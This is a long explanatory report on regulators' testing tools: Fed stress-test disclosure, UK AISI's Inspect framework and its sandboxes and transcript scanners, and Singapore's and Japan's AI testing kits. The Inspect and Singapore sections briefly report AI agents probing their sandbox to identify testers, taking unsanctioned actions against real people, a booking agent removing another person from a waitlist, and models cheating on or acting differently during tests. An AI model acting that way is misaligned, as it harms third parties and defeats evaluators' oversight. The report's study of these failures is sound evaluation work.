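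On 23 December 2024 the Fed said it would propose disclosing its models and taking comments on its scenarios. Industry groups representing JPMorgan Chase, Goldman Sachs and other banks still sued it that month, demanding more transparency and a bigger say in the rules, as 鲍 reports in *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. Michelle Bowman, now the Fed's vice chair for supervision, later said she was disappointed that the Fed had acted "only after a lawsuit became inevitable", as quoted in FindKnowDo's *Fed Proposes Greater Transparency in Stress Testing Framework*.

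### The 2025 proposal and the freeze

The Fed issued two proposals on 24 October 2025, according to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2025). One covered the models and how the Fed would disclose them in future, and the other covered the scenarios for the 2026 test. The Fed put the models' full documentation online straight away, without waiting for comments. PolicyRisk's *Fed to Spill Secrets on Bank Stress Tests* (2025) lists equations, variables, coefficients, assumptions and limitations among the contents. The coefficients set how much each variable, such as unemployment, adds to the projected losses.

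The Federal Reserve's *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025) proposes writing only the disclosure procedure into regulation. The Fed could then change a coefficient in its models without amending a regulation, although it would have to take comments on any material change. In its first question, the Fed asks whether it should also write the models themselves into its regulations, as OFHEO had more or less done.

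Michael Barr voted against the Fed's February 2026 decision to freeze capital buffers until its models reflected public comments. In *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension and Final 2026 Stress Test*, Barr (2026) said he had opposed the comment process because it would make the tests stagnate. He said this was now happening, with buffers stuck "at outdated levels". He wanted the Fed to use the 2026 results, as its rules normally required.

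Barr was probably not asking for higher requirements in this case. The banks' combined capital fell by less in the 2026 test than in any year since the 2020 reform (Campbell, 2026, *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake*), so an ordinary update might well have lowered some banks' buffers.

### What the Fed now publishes

The Fed adopted the final rules on 30 September 2026 by six votes to one, with Barr against. They largely follow the 2025 proposals.

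| | What the Fed publishes each year | What the public can comment on each year |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Full documentation | Material changes, before the Fed adopts them |
| Scenarios | A draft, then the final version | The draft |
| Results | Each bank's projected losses, income and capital | Nothing, though a bank can ask the Fed to reconsider its buffer |

The Fed can make small corrections to its models without asking anyone, so the more broadly the word "material" is interpreted, the longer it would take to change them.

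Banks with large trading businesses will also face two sets of sudden market shocks each year instead of one, and the Fed will count whichever causes the larger loss. That should make the test harder to game, since a trade that protects a bank against one set may not protect it against the other.

The second rule averages test results over two years, so a one-year jump in a bank's buffer is half as big but lasts twice as long. Suppose a bank's capital ratio falls by 3 percentage points in most years' tests but by 5 points in one year's. Leaving dividends aside, its buffer would previously have risen from 3% to 5% for one year and then returned to 3%. With the two-year average, it rises to 4% for two years before returning to 3%.

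The Fed expects its changes to cut the yearly swings in capital requirements by about half, without materially changing requirements overall. Averaging results over two years should halve the typical swing if results vary randomly around a steady level, because the average changes each year by half the difference between the newest result and the one that drops out.

The Fed will start averaging test results in 2028 because it wants to include only results from models that have been through public comment. Averaging applies to banks tested two years in a row. Banks with $100 billion to $250 billion in assets generally take the test every other year, so many of them won't have consecutive results to average.

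### Bowman's case and Barr's dissent

Bowman argues that a test can be both open and strict. In *Welcome remarks* (Bowman, 2025), she said the Fed meant to use the views of the public and the industry to improve the test, and that its documentation would give the reasons for its main modelling choices and describe the models' limitations. She also wanted to fix known faults, including revenue projections that reacted too strongly to a bank's recent performance. When the rules passed, she said they would give the public more assurance that stress losses and capital requirements reflected the risks banks take.

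The Fed's trouble with its own models in 2025 supports her point about volatility, since changes in a capital requirement that come from model noise give no information about the bank. The Fed also argues in its proposal that banks could plan further ahead, and might lend more, if they knew how much capital each line of business would require. Two trade groups, the Bank Policy Institute and the American Bankers Association, made similar points when they welcomed the final rules.

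Barr (2025), in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, gave ten reasons for voting against the proposal, several of them about what banks would do with the models. He expected banks to crowd into assets whose risks the models underestimate, and to make temporary trades that reduce their losses in the test but couldn't be sustained in a real crisis. He also thought a more predictable test would lead banks to hold less capital above the required minimum, because they hold part of that extra capital to absorb surprises from the test.

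Another objection is that a yearly public comment process would slow changes to the Fed's models, which need to be updated quickly as banks invent new products. Barr also predicted a "one-way ratchet", in which banks would object to every choice that raised their requirements and keep quiet about the ones that were too lenient, so the models would gradually become weaker.

Barr thought this had begun before the first comment arrived. He said the proposed changes to the models for credit, trading and operational losses would have raised projected capital ratios in the 2024 or 2025 test by about one percentage point, or roughly $115 billion of capital. The Fed answered that a new revenue model would largely offset this increase. Barr doubted that the offset would last, because the new model relied on banks' own estimates of some income and costs, and banks would have an incentive to make those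 estimates more optimistic. When the Fed adopted the final rules, it also asked for comments on a better model of non-interest income, so this part of the dispute is unresolved.

The Fed and Barr disagree most directly about what a bank will do once it knows how much capital each kind of loan requires. The Fed calls this planning and Barr calls it gaming, and who is right depends on how accurate the model is. If the model is accurate, a bank that moves towards assets with low projected losses becomes safer. If the model is wrong about an asset, the same move can make the bank riskier, as with the developer loans in the example. Publication therefore does the most damage where the model has errors, which is also where outside criticism would be most useful.

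The outsiders with the best data are the banks, which have no reason to report an error in their favour. Academics and public-interest groups might report one, but they don't have the banks' loan records. OFHEO's critics had this problem too.

The Fed does have advantages that OFHEO lacked. It doesn't depend on Congress for its budget, and its rules assume that the models will change. Barr's prediction will prove too pessimistic if the Fed regularly adopts changes that raise requirements over the banks' objections, and right if nearly every material change lowers them. If he is right, the Fed will find it hard to reverse course because, as he pointed out, it can't withdraw details it has published. Those details will stay useful to banks until the models change.

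Christopher Appel, a former Fed official now at the campaign group Better Markets, would rather the Fed stopped using the test to set capital requirements. He wants supervisors to use it flexibly to look for weaknesses and challenge banks' assumptions. Barr has suggested something similar. Banks would then gain much less by gaming the test, and the Fed would have less reason to keep it secret.

### Code, parameters and scenarios

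An agency can release a test's code, parameters or scenarios separately, and each is useful to a firm in a different way.

Publishing a test's code or equations shows which facts affect the result and which don't. OFHEO's model, for example, left out borrowers' incomes. The more the equations leave out, the more publication helps firms game the test. NIST's published cryptography tests offer no useful shortcut to passing, but a model of mortgage defaults always leaves something out.

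Parameters are more sensitive, because they let a firm calculate the effect of each choice on its result. A bank that knows only that the Fed's model treats developers separately can't tell whether to lend to them, but if it also knows that the projected loss is 3%, it can work out how much to lend. An agency also can't hide parameters inside a program that it lets firms run freely, because a firm could change one input at a time and work out the parameters from the results. If the Fed wanted to keep its parameters secret, it would have to go on running the test itself.

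For scenarios, the timing of publication matters most. A bank that learns the details of a market shock early enough can buy protection against that shock. If the Fed measures a bank's holdings as of a date before it reveals the scenario, the bank can't rearrange them for that year's test. The EU's random checks on CO2MPAS results relied on the same sequence. Barr worries that the Fed's new guides for designing scenarios will make the scenarios predictable before the Fed publishes them.

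An agency can replace a scenario more easily than it can replace a model. The EPA can invent a new driving cycle, and AI testers who publish their software can write new questions and keep those private. A leaked scenario is of little use to a bank once the Fed writes the next one, but a model coefficient stays useful until the Fed re-estimates it. OFHEO never re-estimated the coefficients in its own model.

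## How does the UK's open-source AI testing tool work, and who uses it?

UK AISI runs many of its tests of AI models on Inspect, a program it wrote and released for free in May 2024. Users supply the questions, the marking method and any pass mark, so Inspect itself contains no judgement about which models are safe. UK AISI therefore revealed much less by publishing Inspect than the Federal Reserve did by publishing the coefficients of its stress test models.

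### From question to score

UK AISI's documentation for Inspect describes three main parts of a test. The dataset is a table of questions with target answers. The solver gets an answer from the model, and the scorer marks it. A test in which the model runs programs also needs a sandbox, an isolated computer where those programs should do no damage. Inspect saves a log of the whole run.

An example in the documentation adapts the Sally-Anne test, which psychologists use to see whether a child understands that other people can be wrong. In one item, Hannah and Noah are on a patio, and a sweater is in a bucket. Noah leaves, and Hannah moves the sweater to the pantry. The question is where Hannah will look for the sweater.

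1. Inspect takes the story and the question from the dataset but holds back the target answer, "pantry".
2. The solver adds an instruction to reason step by step and sends the text to the model.
3. The solver asks the model to criticise its own answer and improve it.
4. The scorer gives the final answer and the target to a grading model, which decides whether they agree.
5. Inspect marks the item correct or incorrect and adds the exchange to the log.

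Hannah moved the sweater herself, so she'll look in the pantry. In the usual puzzle, the person who left looks in the old place, so a model that had only memorised that puzzle might answer "the bucket".

Even this item is hard to mark. A simple scorer could search the answer for the word "pantry", but it would also pass the wrong answer "in the bucket, not the pantry". A grading model should mark that answer wrong, though it can also make mistakes. By default, the model being tested grades its own answers, but UK AISI's *Tutorial* shows how to choose another model. NIST's cryptography server does not have this marking problem because a computer can check the answers exactly.

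A written answer can't show whether a model could break into a computer, so the tutorial also has a "capture the flag" exercise, in which the model must find hidden text on a Linux machine. Here the solver is a loop in which the model chooses a command, Inspect runs it in the sandbox and returns the output, and the model chooses what to do next. The model can submit up to three answers, and the run ends after 30 messages. Marking only requires checking whether the submitted answer contains the hidden text.

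### The sandbox

Inspect runs outside the sandbox and sends the model's commands into it. UK AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* explains that existing sandboxes were too restrictive for realistic tests. Some could run Python code safely but gave the model no access to files or the internet.

The institute released three plugins of its own in August 2025. One runs the test in Docker containers, which are quick to set up. Another uses Kubernetes to manage larger groups of containers that imitate more complex systems. The third, for high-risk tests, uses Proxmox to create virtual machines, which are harder to escape because they don't share the host computer's operating system. A written protocol helps the evaluator decide which tools the model may use, how strongly to protect the host, and what the model can reach over a network.

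These precautions have limits. UK AISI warned that a model might one day attack Inspect's own code from inside the sandbox. According to UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work*, an agent in one of its sandboxes worked out the institute's name and a human operator's identity despite countermeasures. *Updates on AISI's work* also describes a separate cyber test in which agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. A model that can tell who is testing it could behave differently during the test, as Volkswagen's cars did in laboratory emissions tests.

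### What a score of 60% means

UK AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* says that the institute most often reports an average pass rate, the share of attempts that succeeded. Inspect can also calculate a standard error, which estimates how much the pass rate would typically vary if the evaluator drew a different set of similar tasks. For a test that marks each task pass or fail, it is roughly

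standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the pass rate and n is the number of tasks. FeatureBench, a coding test that UK AISI lists among those available for Inspect, has a full version with 200 tasks and a cheaper one with 30. Suppose a model passes 60% of the tasks in each.

| Tasks | Passed | Standard error | Two standard errors either side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 18 | 8.9 points | 42% to 78% |
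| 200 | 120 | 3.5 points | 53% to 67% |

The range in the last column should contain the model's true rate about 95% of the time. Halving the standard error requires four times as many tasks, and a single task can take an agent hours.

Suppose a second model passes 132 of the 200 tasks, or 66%. The standard error of the difference is √(3.5² + 3.3²), or about 4.8 points. The 6-point gap could easily be luck, so it would be premature to conclude that the second model is better. Comparing the models task by task would usually give a more precise answer, since both attempted the same tasks.

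Repeating each task helps less than it seems to. If the evaluator runs all 200 tasks five times and the model passes the same 120 every time, putting 1,000 attempts into the formula gives a standard error of 1.5 points. The correct standard error is still 3.5 points, because the repeats add no information about how the model would do on other tasks.

The formula is most misleading when a model fails every task, because it then gives a standard error of zero. A model that fails all 200 tasks in a test may still have a dangerous ability. If it succeeds 1.5% of the time, it would fail 200 independent tasks in a row about once in 20 tests, but an attacker who tried 100 times with it would have a 78% chance of succeeding at least once.

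Adding tasks doesn't correct a biased test either. Suppose the grading model accepts one in ten wrong answers. A model with a true pass rate of 60% would score about 64%, and a larger sample would only make the evaluator more confident in the wrong number. A score can also be too low because the evaluator stopped the model too soon. UK AISI's *Optimal stopping* says that tests with fixed computing limits can systematically understate what agents can do, especially newer agents.

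### Finding out why a model failed

A pass rate doesn't show whether a model failed because it lacked an ability, refused to help, or tried to use a tool that wasn't installed. The evidence is in the transcript, the log of everything the model wrote and did. But UK AISI produces thousands of transcripts, each dozens of pages long, and nobody can read them all.

UK AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* introduces Scout, a program that the institute built with the nonprofit Meridian Labs and presented in early 2026. Scout runs "scanners" over test transcripts. A scanner might use an AI model to check whether the tested model refused the task or seemed to know it was being tested.

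Scanners can be wrong too, so the institute's seven recommended steps include comparing a sample of their findings with human judgements. One person can check whether a piece of code was valid, but several may need to judge whether an answer was harmful. An evaluator who finds many refusals can then try to get round them and run the test again.

The American testing centre, then called CAISI, also had far too many transcripts to review by hand when it wanted to find models that cheated on its tests, so it used Inspect to build an AI-based review system. CAISI says in *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* that it also influenced the design of Scout's features. In October 2026, UK AISI added another program, Transect, which helps an evaluator follow a long run, pick out the parts that need a closer look, and check an interpretation against the transcript.

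### When to stop a test

Some tests now use hundreds of millions of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. In August 2026 UK AISI released optstop, an add-on that ends part of a test when further runs would add little information. In the FeatureBench example, an evaluator who accepted a standard error of 5 points could stop after about 96 tasks instead of 200.

Optstop uses a more elaborate statistical model than this, because some tasks need more repeats than others. It stops the test when the estimated success rate is precise enough or its range of uncertainty has stopped changing. Otherwise, the test runs to its planned end. When the estimated rate is below 1%, optstop requires more data before stopping, since a single rare success may be what the evaluator is looking for.

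An evaluator could game a test by watching the score and stopping when it looked good. With optstop, the evaluator sets the required precision in advance, and the program records each decision to stop and the reason for it.

UK AISI tried optstop with three kinds of scoring, each at three levels of model performance. It cut the number of planned runs by between 57% and 97% without affecting the estimated scores. The institute acknowledges that the reduction would be smaller for a test planned with fewer unnecessary runs. The benchmarks it names test mathematics, science and writing, so the result is less certain for the long agent tasks where cutting runs would help most.

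### Ready-made tests and the Playbook

Researchers often publish a test with code that works on their own computers, then stop maintaining it. Inspect Evals, launched in November 2024, collects such tests and adapts them to run on Inspect. The collection had more than 90 tests by September 2025 and over 200 by June 2026, covering subjects such as coding, reasoning and general knowledge.

A shared collection of tests saves evaluators from rebuilding each one, but they can't assume every version works. Arcadia Impact's *Inspect Evals*, a funding appeal from the organisation that then maintained the collection, summarises complaints from six UK AISI staff and two at CAISI. Some tests crashed. Others finished but gave a wrong result, because a tool was badly configured or the model had found a way to cheat. Users had to do their own checks, which duplicated work the collection was supposed to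 save them.

In June 2026 the institute published more of the equipment behind its tests. UK AISI's *Releasing AISI’s Engineering Playbook* divides it into five layers:

| Layer | What it provides |
|---|---|
| Evaluate | The framework for writing, running and comparing tests |
| Isolate | Sandboxes, with stronger ones for riskier work |
| Connect | A link to the companies that supply the models, with records of use and control over costs |
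| Run | The researcher's working platform, including the machine, data and computing power |
| Scale | Supercomputer capacity for the largest models whose weights anyone can download |

A researcher can use just one of the five layers, while a government could use all five as a plan for its own testing institute. The Playbook links to the code that UK AISI has published. A new institute would still need computers, staff and access to the models.

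### What UK AISI keeps private

UK AISI publishes its tools much more freely than its test content. Inspect Evals is mostly made up of benchmarks that were already public. The institute withholds its sensitive material on chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks, which could help attackers or end up in developers' training data.

Jay Bailey, who leads technology and standards for Inspect Evals, suggests asking, before publishing a test, whether you would be happy for AI companies to train on it. The answer might be yes for a test of moral reasoning. But if the test measures dangerous knowledge, a developer could train its model to refuse or fail those particular questions without removing the underlying ability.

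This secrecy limits what outsiders can verify. JJ Allaire, the engineer who created Inspect, argued in *Case Study* (2024) that open source lets independent researchers validate the platform's methods and results. Researchers can check how Inspect calculates a standard error, but they would need the questions, marking guide and transcripts to check a finding about biological weapons.

### Who has adopted it

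Apollo Research, a London AI safety lab that tests models for deception, among other things, has given the clearest account of deciding to switch to Inspect, the government's framework. Apollo had already run tens of thousands of test items on a framework it wrote itself. In late 2024, after a three-month trial of Inspect, it decided to drop its own framework and build all its new tests on Inspect.

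In *Apollo is adopting Inspect*, Apollo Research says it was concerned that moving old tests could take weeks, that a general tool would suit its work less closely, and that somebody else would decide which features came first. The Inspect team helped win Apollo over by often answering complicated questions within hours and adding many features the morning after Apollo asked for them.

Apollo had said it expected Inspect to add features such as secure sandboxes, so in choosing the tool it was relying on the team's future work as well as the finished product. The Playbook announcement makes that decision sound a little more settled than it was, because UK AISI says only that Apollo cited features that would have taken it months to build.

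METR, an American nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, also had its own system, Vivaria. METR's *Comparison with Inspect* (August 2024) contrasted Vivaria's central server with Inspect, which a researcher runs from the command line. METR's *Vivaria* page now says that METR is moving to Inspect and recommends Inspect for new projects.

METR wanted some of the advantages of a central service, so it built one called *Hawk* around Inspect, the government's tool. Hawk runs Inspect tests on cloud computers, handles the credentials for each model and collects the results in a shared database. A METR engineer quoted in the Playbook announcement calls Inspect "absolutely central" to METR's evaluations.

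The US government's CAISI says it uses Inspect to run its evaluations. A UK AISI researcher quoted in Arcadia's appeal says CAISI based its version of Cybench, a hacking test, on the one in Inspect Evals. UK AISI says other government institutions have adopted Inspect too, but doesn't name them in the announcement.

The evidence that AI developers use Inspect is weaker. Husain (2025), in *Inspect AI, An OSS Python Library For LLM Evals*, writes that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Grok have adopted it. This is a secondhand account, written just after Husain hosted a lecture by Allaire. "Adopted" could also mean anything from one team's experiments to the tests before every release. The AI Security Institute reported in November 2024 that frontier labs were among Inspect's contributors, which shows that their engineers had worked with the code. A system card, the safety report that a developer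 publishes with a model, would be stronger evidence if it named Inspect as the source of particular results.

Anthropic has been more specific about its own tool, Petri, which uses one AI model to probe another for behaviour such as deception. It says Petri has been part of its alignment assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. UK AISI has also made Petri a major part of its tests for whether models would sabotage safety research.

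More than 240 people had contributed to Inspect's main program by June 2026, up from over 50 in November 2024. In *1 month full time contributing software to Inspect*, Duong reports that one privately funded project had 56 changes accepted across Inspect and its related programs over seven months.

Adam Beaumont, who directs UK AISI, calls its collection the world's "most widely used government-backed evaluation tools" in *Our 2025 year in review* (2025) and gives no user figures. The claim is plausible, but few governments publish such tools.

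### Using the tool without accepting the verdict

Inspect has no official server and issues no certificate. An AI developer can write its own questions, choose its own grading model, run the test on its own computers and keep the result private. Using Inspect also doesn't commit the developer to accepting UK AISI's conclusions about its models. By contrast, a European truck maker has to use the result VECTO calculates, and a cryptography company needs a result from NIST's server.

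Apollo and METR's use of the software is also weak evidence about whether AI developers trust the institute, because both are evaluators themselves. They had the same engineering problems as UK AISI and were glad to stop solving them separately. Their use of it is good evidence that the software works well and that the team that builds it is responsive.

Sharing the software could reduce one source of conflict between governments. OpenAI and Anthropic had objected that British and American testers used different methods. With the same framework, the two institutes can rerun each other's tests without rewriting them. They could still get different scores if one allowed the model more attempts, a longer run or better tools.

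### Who maintains Inspect

Allaire had founded RStudio, which makes widely used software for statisticians, and he developed Inspect during what Husain describes as a sabbatical at the institute. He has since founded Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, and Inspect is now a joint project of Meridian and the institute. UK AISI's *Inspect* documentation credits both, and the code remains in the British government's online repository. Anthropic describes Inspect as one of Meridian's tools.

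Meridian also develops Petri, which Anthropic handed over in May 2026 so that people would see it as independent of any AI company. This is convenient for evaluators, but it makes one organization responsible for many shared tools. An error in a shared scorer could affect tests by a developer, a nonprofit and two governments at once, much as an error in the Fed's model can affect every bank.

Evaluators have alternatives to Inspect. Stanford University's HELM framework compares models on published sets of scenarios. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, makes Docent, which, like Scout, searches agents' transcripts for problems. In one demonstration, Docent found that an agent had tried to use software packages missing from its test environment. Evaluators don't always have to choose between Inspect and a rival framework. UK AISI's *inspect-evals 0.22.0* (2026) describes an add-on that lets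 Inspect run tests written for another framework, Harbor.

### What happens if the money runs out

Inspect has an MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change or sell the code as long as they keep the copyright notice. If UK AISI and Meridian stopped working on it, users could keep their copies and continue developing it themselves. Inspect also doesn't depend on a rule that a government could repeal, unlike the EPA's truck program, which lost its official purpose when America's greenhouse gas rules were repealed.

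Inspect needs engineers to maintain it because companies change how outside programs connect to their models, and the software libraries underneath Inspect change too. Arcadia reported that one library's new version stopped some tests in Inspect Evals from working. Other changes altered how a test ran without anyone noticing, which would make new scores hard to compare with old ones. The collection's maintainers argue in *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository* (2025) that AI tests need more statistical care and community coordination than ordinary software.

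Inspect Evals has already faced a funding shortage. In autumn 2025 Arcadia asked UK AISI to fund the equivalent of three full-time staff. It expected to receive £53,000 for three months, enough for only 1.2 staff, partly because the sum now had to cover VAT. Arcadia calculated that it would have only about two-thirds of the engineering time needed to answer bug reports and code submissions promptly. It warned that without more money it might have to stop most of that work or give up much of its management.

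Arcadia asked private donors for $50,000 and got it. With that small sum, a few individuals rescued a collection that government testers in the UK and the US were relying on. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, contributed $10,000 from a grant fund and said that a large funder ought to provide hundreds of thousands or millions.

By September 2026 Generality Labs, a London nonprofit, had taken over the collection. It accepts code only from contributors it has approved in advance, though anyone can report a fault or list their own tests in a public register. Reviewing outsiders' code had been a growing burden for the previous maintainers.

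Inspect itself is probably at less risk of being abandoned than the collection, since METR and other organisations with their own engineers need it to work. Apollo thought in 2024 that the team would maintain it for "at least a few years". If the team stopped, it would be harder for a small research group, which could keep the code but might not be able to repair it.

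## Do companies use a regulator's testing tool when no law requires it?

Some companies use these tools voluntarily, but there is no good public count of them. European truck makers have to run VECTO and US federal agencies have to run ScubaGear, while companies in Singapore don't have to use the AI testing tools their government has released since 2022. In the best-documented use, outside testers had examined only 30 AI applications through a government-backed scheme by May 2026.

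Singapore is a useful case because the first of these tools, AI Verify, was developed by two regulators, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which oversees telecommunications and media, and the Personal Data Protection Commission, which oversees privacy. The UK's Inspect has mostly attracted professional evaluators, but Singapore wants organizations that use AI, such as airlines, banks and hospitals, to test their systems too.

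### A report without a pass mark

AI Verify combines technical tests of a model with a checklist about how the company manages it. The original technical tests were for models that sort cases into categories or predict a number, such as one that screens job applicants. The company runs the software on its own computers, so it doesn't have to hand over its model or data. According to the AI Verify Foundation's *AI Governance Testing Framework and Toolkit* (2023), the tests cover three properties:

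- fairness, meaning whether results differ between groups such as men and women
- explainability, meaning which inputs influence the model's decisions most
- robustness, meaning how well the model copes with altered inputs, such as blurred images

The checklist is much longer. The version in the AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Testing Framework* has 106 checks under 11 principles, including 17 checks on safety and 14 on accountability. Each check describes something the company should do and the evidence it should keep. For example, under one transparency check, the company should have a policy on communicating with consumers and keep a document that sets out the policy.

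The software then produces a report for developers, managers and business partners, according to MDDI's *Singapore launches world's first AI testing framework and toolkit to promote transparency*, the government's 2022 announcement. The report contains no pass or fail result. The company states how its model should perform, and the tests check that claim. The Future of Privacy Forum's *AI Verify* also describes the tool as a way for companies to demonstrate their claims rather than a definition of ethical standards.

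A regulator has a good technical reason to leave out a pass mark. Suppose a bank's model assesses 1,000 loan applicants from each of two groups, and 500 people in one group and 300 in the other would repay. A perfect model approves exactly those 800 people, so its error rate is zero for both groups. But it approves 50% of one group and 30% of the other, a gap of 20 percentage points. To set a pass mark, a regulator would have to choose between comparing error rates and comparing approval rates, and the best choice for a lender might be wrong for a hospital.

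IMDA and the privacy commission released a trial version of AI Verify in May 2022. In June 2023 they made the code public and set up the AI Verify Foundation, a nonprofit subsidiary of IMDA with companies as members. The foundation's premier members include Google and Aicadium, the AI centre of the state investor Temasek, according to IMDA's *What the Premier Members of AI Verify Foundation have to say*.

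### Moonshot and the chatbots

By the time AI Verify became open source, companies were quickly adopting chatbots, which it couldn't test. IMDA released a separate tool for testing chatbots, Project Moonshot, on 31 May 2024, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Singapore launches generative AI testing toolkit Project Moonshot to address LLM safety* (2024). That was 18 months after ChatGPT came out. The AI Verify checklist didn't cover generative AI until May 2025.

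Moonshot runs benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions with a scoring method. It also helps with red-teaming, in which a person or program tries to provoke a bad answer. The AI Verify Foundation's *Moonshot Primer* (2024) says that Moonshot includes benchmarks from Stanford's HELM and Google's BIG-bench. Companies can add their own questions and control who sees the results.

Unlike AI Verify, Moonshot can give a grade. The AI Verify Foundation's *Run Starter Kit for LLM-based App Testing* explains how to test for leaks of confidential data. The user connects an application, chooses how many prompts to send it, and picks another AI model to judge the answers. Moonshot converts the final score into a rating from A to E. A customer could easily mistake an A for government approval.

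### Testing the application, not just the model

A hospital chatbot can fail even if its language model is sound, for example by retrieving the wrong page of the hospital's guidelines. The AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* argues that most work on AI testing had focused on the underlying models and neglected such applications. It also points out that a hospital can tolerate fewer errors than a shop's customer service desk, which is another reason not to set one pass mark for everyone.

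The AI Verify Foundation and IMDA launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot in February 2025 to find out how to test applications in practice. They brought together 16 specialist testing firms and 17 organisations that used generative AI. About half of the 33 participants were based in Singapore. The foundation reports that 16 of the 17 applications were already in use, although seven were in beta or open only to a limited group.

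Human experts were essential at every stage of the pilot's testing, from designing the tests to interpreting the results, according to EDB's *Initiative by IMDA, AI Verify Foundation tests AI accuracy, trustworthiness*. This limits how much a free tool can save a company, which still needs somebody who knows what to test.

IMDA used lessons from the pilot to write guidelines, the *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), and consulted more than 60 companies on them. The draft covered false answers, undesirable content, data leaks and malicious prompts. The final version, published in January 2026, also covers bias in decisions. The guidelines are voluntary, and Moonshot includes tests based on them.

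In October 2026 IMDA added a kit for AI agents, which can act on a user's behalf. *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents for safety* (Chee, 2026) reports that an agent asked to book a gym class exploited a weakness in the booking system to remove another person from the waiting list. The agent might have passed a test that only checked for a booking. The new kit therefore also checks which tools an agent used, what information it accessed and whether it respected its permissions.

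### The bankers' version

Singapore's financial regulator, the Monetary Authority of Singapore, has its own toolkit, Veritas. The original version, released in February 2022, helped banks and insurers assess the fairness of their AI systems. Version 2.0, released in June 2023, added assessments of ethics, accountability and transparency.

The regulator led the Veritas project, but industry did much of the building. Fintech News Singapore's *MAS releases open source AI toolkit to promote responsible use* names Accenture and Bank of China as the main developers, in a consortium of 31 companies. BNY Mellon and three Singaporean banks, DBS, OCBC and UOB, helped to test the toolkit. The consortium also published lessons from trials by seven financial institutions. These figures cover participation in development, and there is no good figure for how many institutions have used Veritas since.

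### Members, downloads and tests

It is easy to overestimate the use of AI Verify and Moonshot, because the most visible numbers measure something else.

| What is counted | Best available figure | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation members | About 60 general members soon after the 2023 launch, plus the premier members | Interest in the project |
| Downloads | No good figure | – |
| Moonshot's code page | 308 stars and 59 forks, February 2026 | Developers' interest in the code |
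| Published user stories | 7, August 2026 | Some real use, chosen by the foundation |
| Companies' own tests with AI Verify or Moonshot | No good figure | – |
| Applications tested by outside firms through the foundation's scheme | 30, May 2026 | Completed or supported tests |

The figures for Moonshot's code come from Ecosyste.ms, a site that indexes open-source software. A star is a bookmark, and a fork is a developer's copy of the code, often made to change it. One company could run hundreds of tests without adding to either number.

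The seven stories in the AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify users* involve only six organisations, because Singapore Airlines and the testing firm Resaro each appear twice. The others are Dell, IBM, the hiring software company X0PA and STRIDES Digital, which used AI Verify on a system that predicts when electric car chargers will be busy. Singapore Airlines and X0PA had advised on the tool's development, so they are weak evidence that it attracts companies with no previous connection to it.

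The 30 tested applications are better evidence. They come from the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, which continued the pilot's work, and cover 14 sectors and 12 countries or territories, according to the AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange, ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026). The 30 probably include the pilot's 17, since the latest group had 13. In that group, Guardrails AI tested a chatbot that helps junior doctors at Changi General Hospital look up clinical guidelines, and Vulcan tested a Thai bank group's internal chatbot in Thai, English and a mixture of the two.

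These tests followed Singapore's guidelines, but the testers didn't necessarily use its software. The figure for use of the software could be much higher or lower, and IMDA may not know it because companies run AI Verify and Moonshot privately.

### Why companies volunteer

A free tool saves a company from building its own, as Inspect did for Apollo Research. Singapore also tries to make AI Verify's paperwork useful abroad by matching its checks to NIST's framework for managing AI risks and to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. The AI Verify Foundation's *Resource Library* says that the match with NIST's framework should reduce the cost of meeting several sets of requirements. The saving is probably real but limited, because a company that wants an ISO certificate still needs a separate audit.

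In April 2026 Singapore proposed an international standard for testing generative AI, ISO/IEC 42119-8. EnterpriseSG's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* says the proposal builds on AI Verify and the Starter Kit. If other countries adopt the standard, companies that already use Singapore's tools will have a head start in meeting it.

Companies also have customers to reassure. X0PA sells hiring software to other companies, which have good reason to ask whether it discriminates. Firms that sell testing and advice benefit too. In the AI Verify Foundation's *What our general members say*, the software company Amdocs says it will build AI Verify into its services. Another member expects the foundation's tools to help companies show compliance and get to market faster and more cheaply. Members wrote these statements for publication to explain why they joined, so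 the statements don't show that the tools saved time or money.

Some companies may also hope that voluntary testing will keep compulsory rules light. They are unlikely to say so openly, but BGA, a member of the foundation, comes close when it describes the foundation as a chance for companies to shape how testing and regulation develop. Other members mention meeting regulators' expectations, and for them the tool may be a cheap way to prepare for future rules.

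### What Japanese companies said was missing

The most candid account of what keeps companies from using these tools comes from Japan. The Japan AI Safety Institute supports government and industry but is not a regulator. Twelve ministries and agencies take part, and a public technology agency houses its staff, according to J-AISI (2026). In September 2025 the institute released a free, open-source tool for testing AI systems against ten criteria, including fairness, privacy and resistance to attack. A month later it set up a task force with companies such as NTT, NEC, Fujitsu and Microsoft, and the task force's members tried the tool.

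J-AISI's *AI Safety Evaluation Environment Task Force Study Report (FY2025 Edition) Summary* (2026) reports that participating companies found it hard to quantify the return on AI safety spending, so their risk staff had trouble competing for money with the teams deploying AI. The tool also had too little ready-made test data for different uses. These companies took part because they were interested in AI safety, so others probably have even less patience with such problems.

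The task force also complained about the lack of clear thresholds. Without them, staff often weren't confident enough to make decisions, which could delay the use of AI. The task force wanted minimum and recommended standards for different levels of risk, although it recognised that a threshold would be hard to validate. A voluntary tool with no pass mark is less threatening to companies but also less useful, because a company that learns its chatbot gave harmful answers to 3% of test prompts still doesn't know whether to release it.

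Experts whom the task force interviewed suggested a stronger incentive, which was to let test results serve as evidence of reasonable care that could help a company in a lawsuit. Companies would then have a reason to test even if their customers never asked them to.

### Can a company look safe cheaply?

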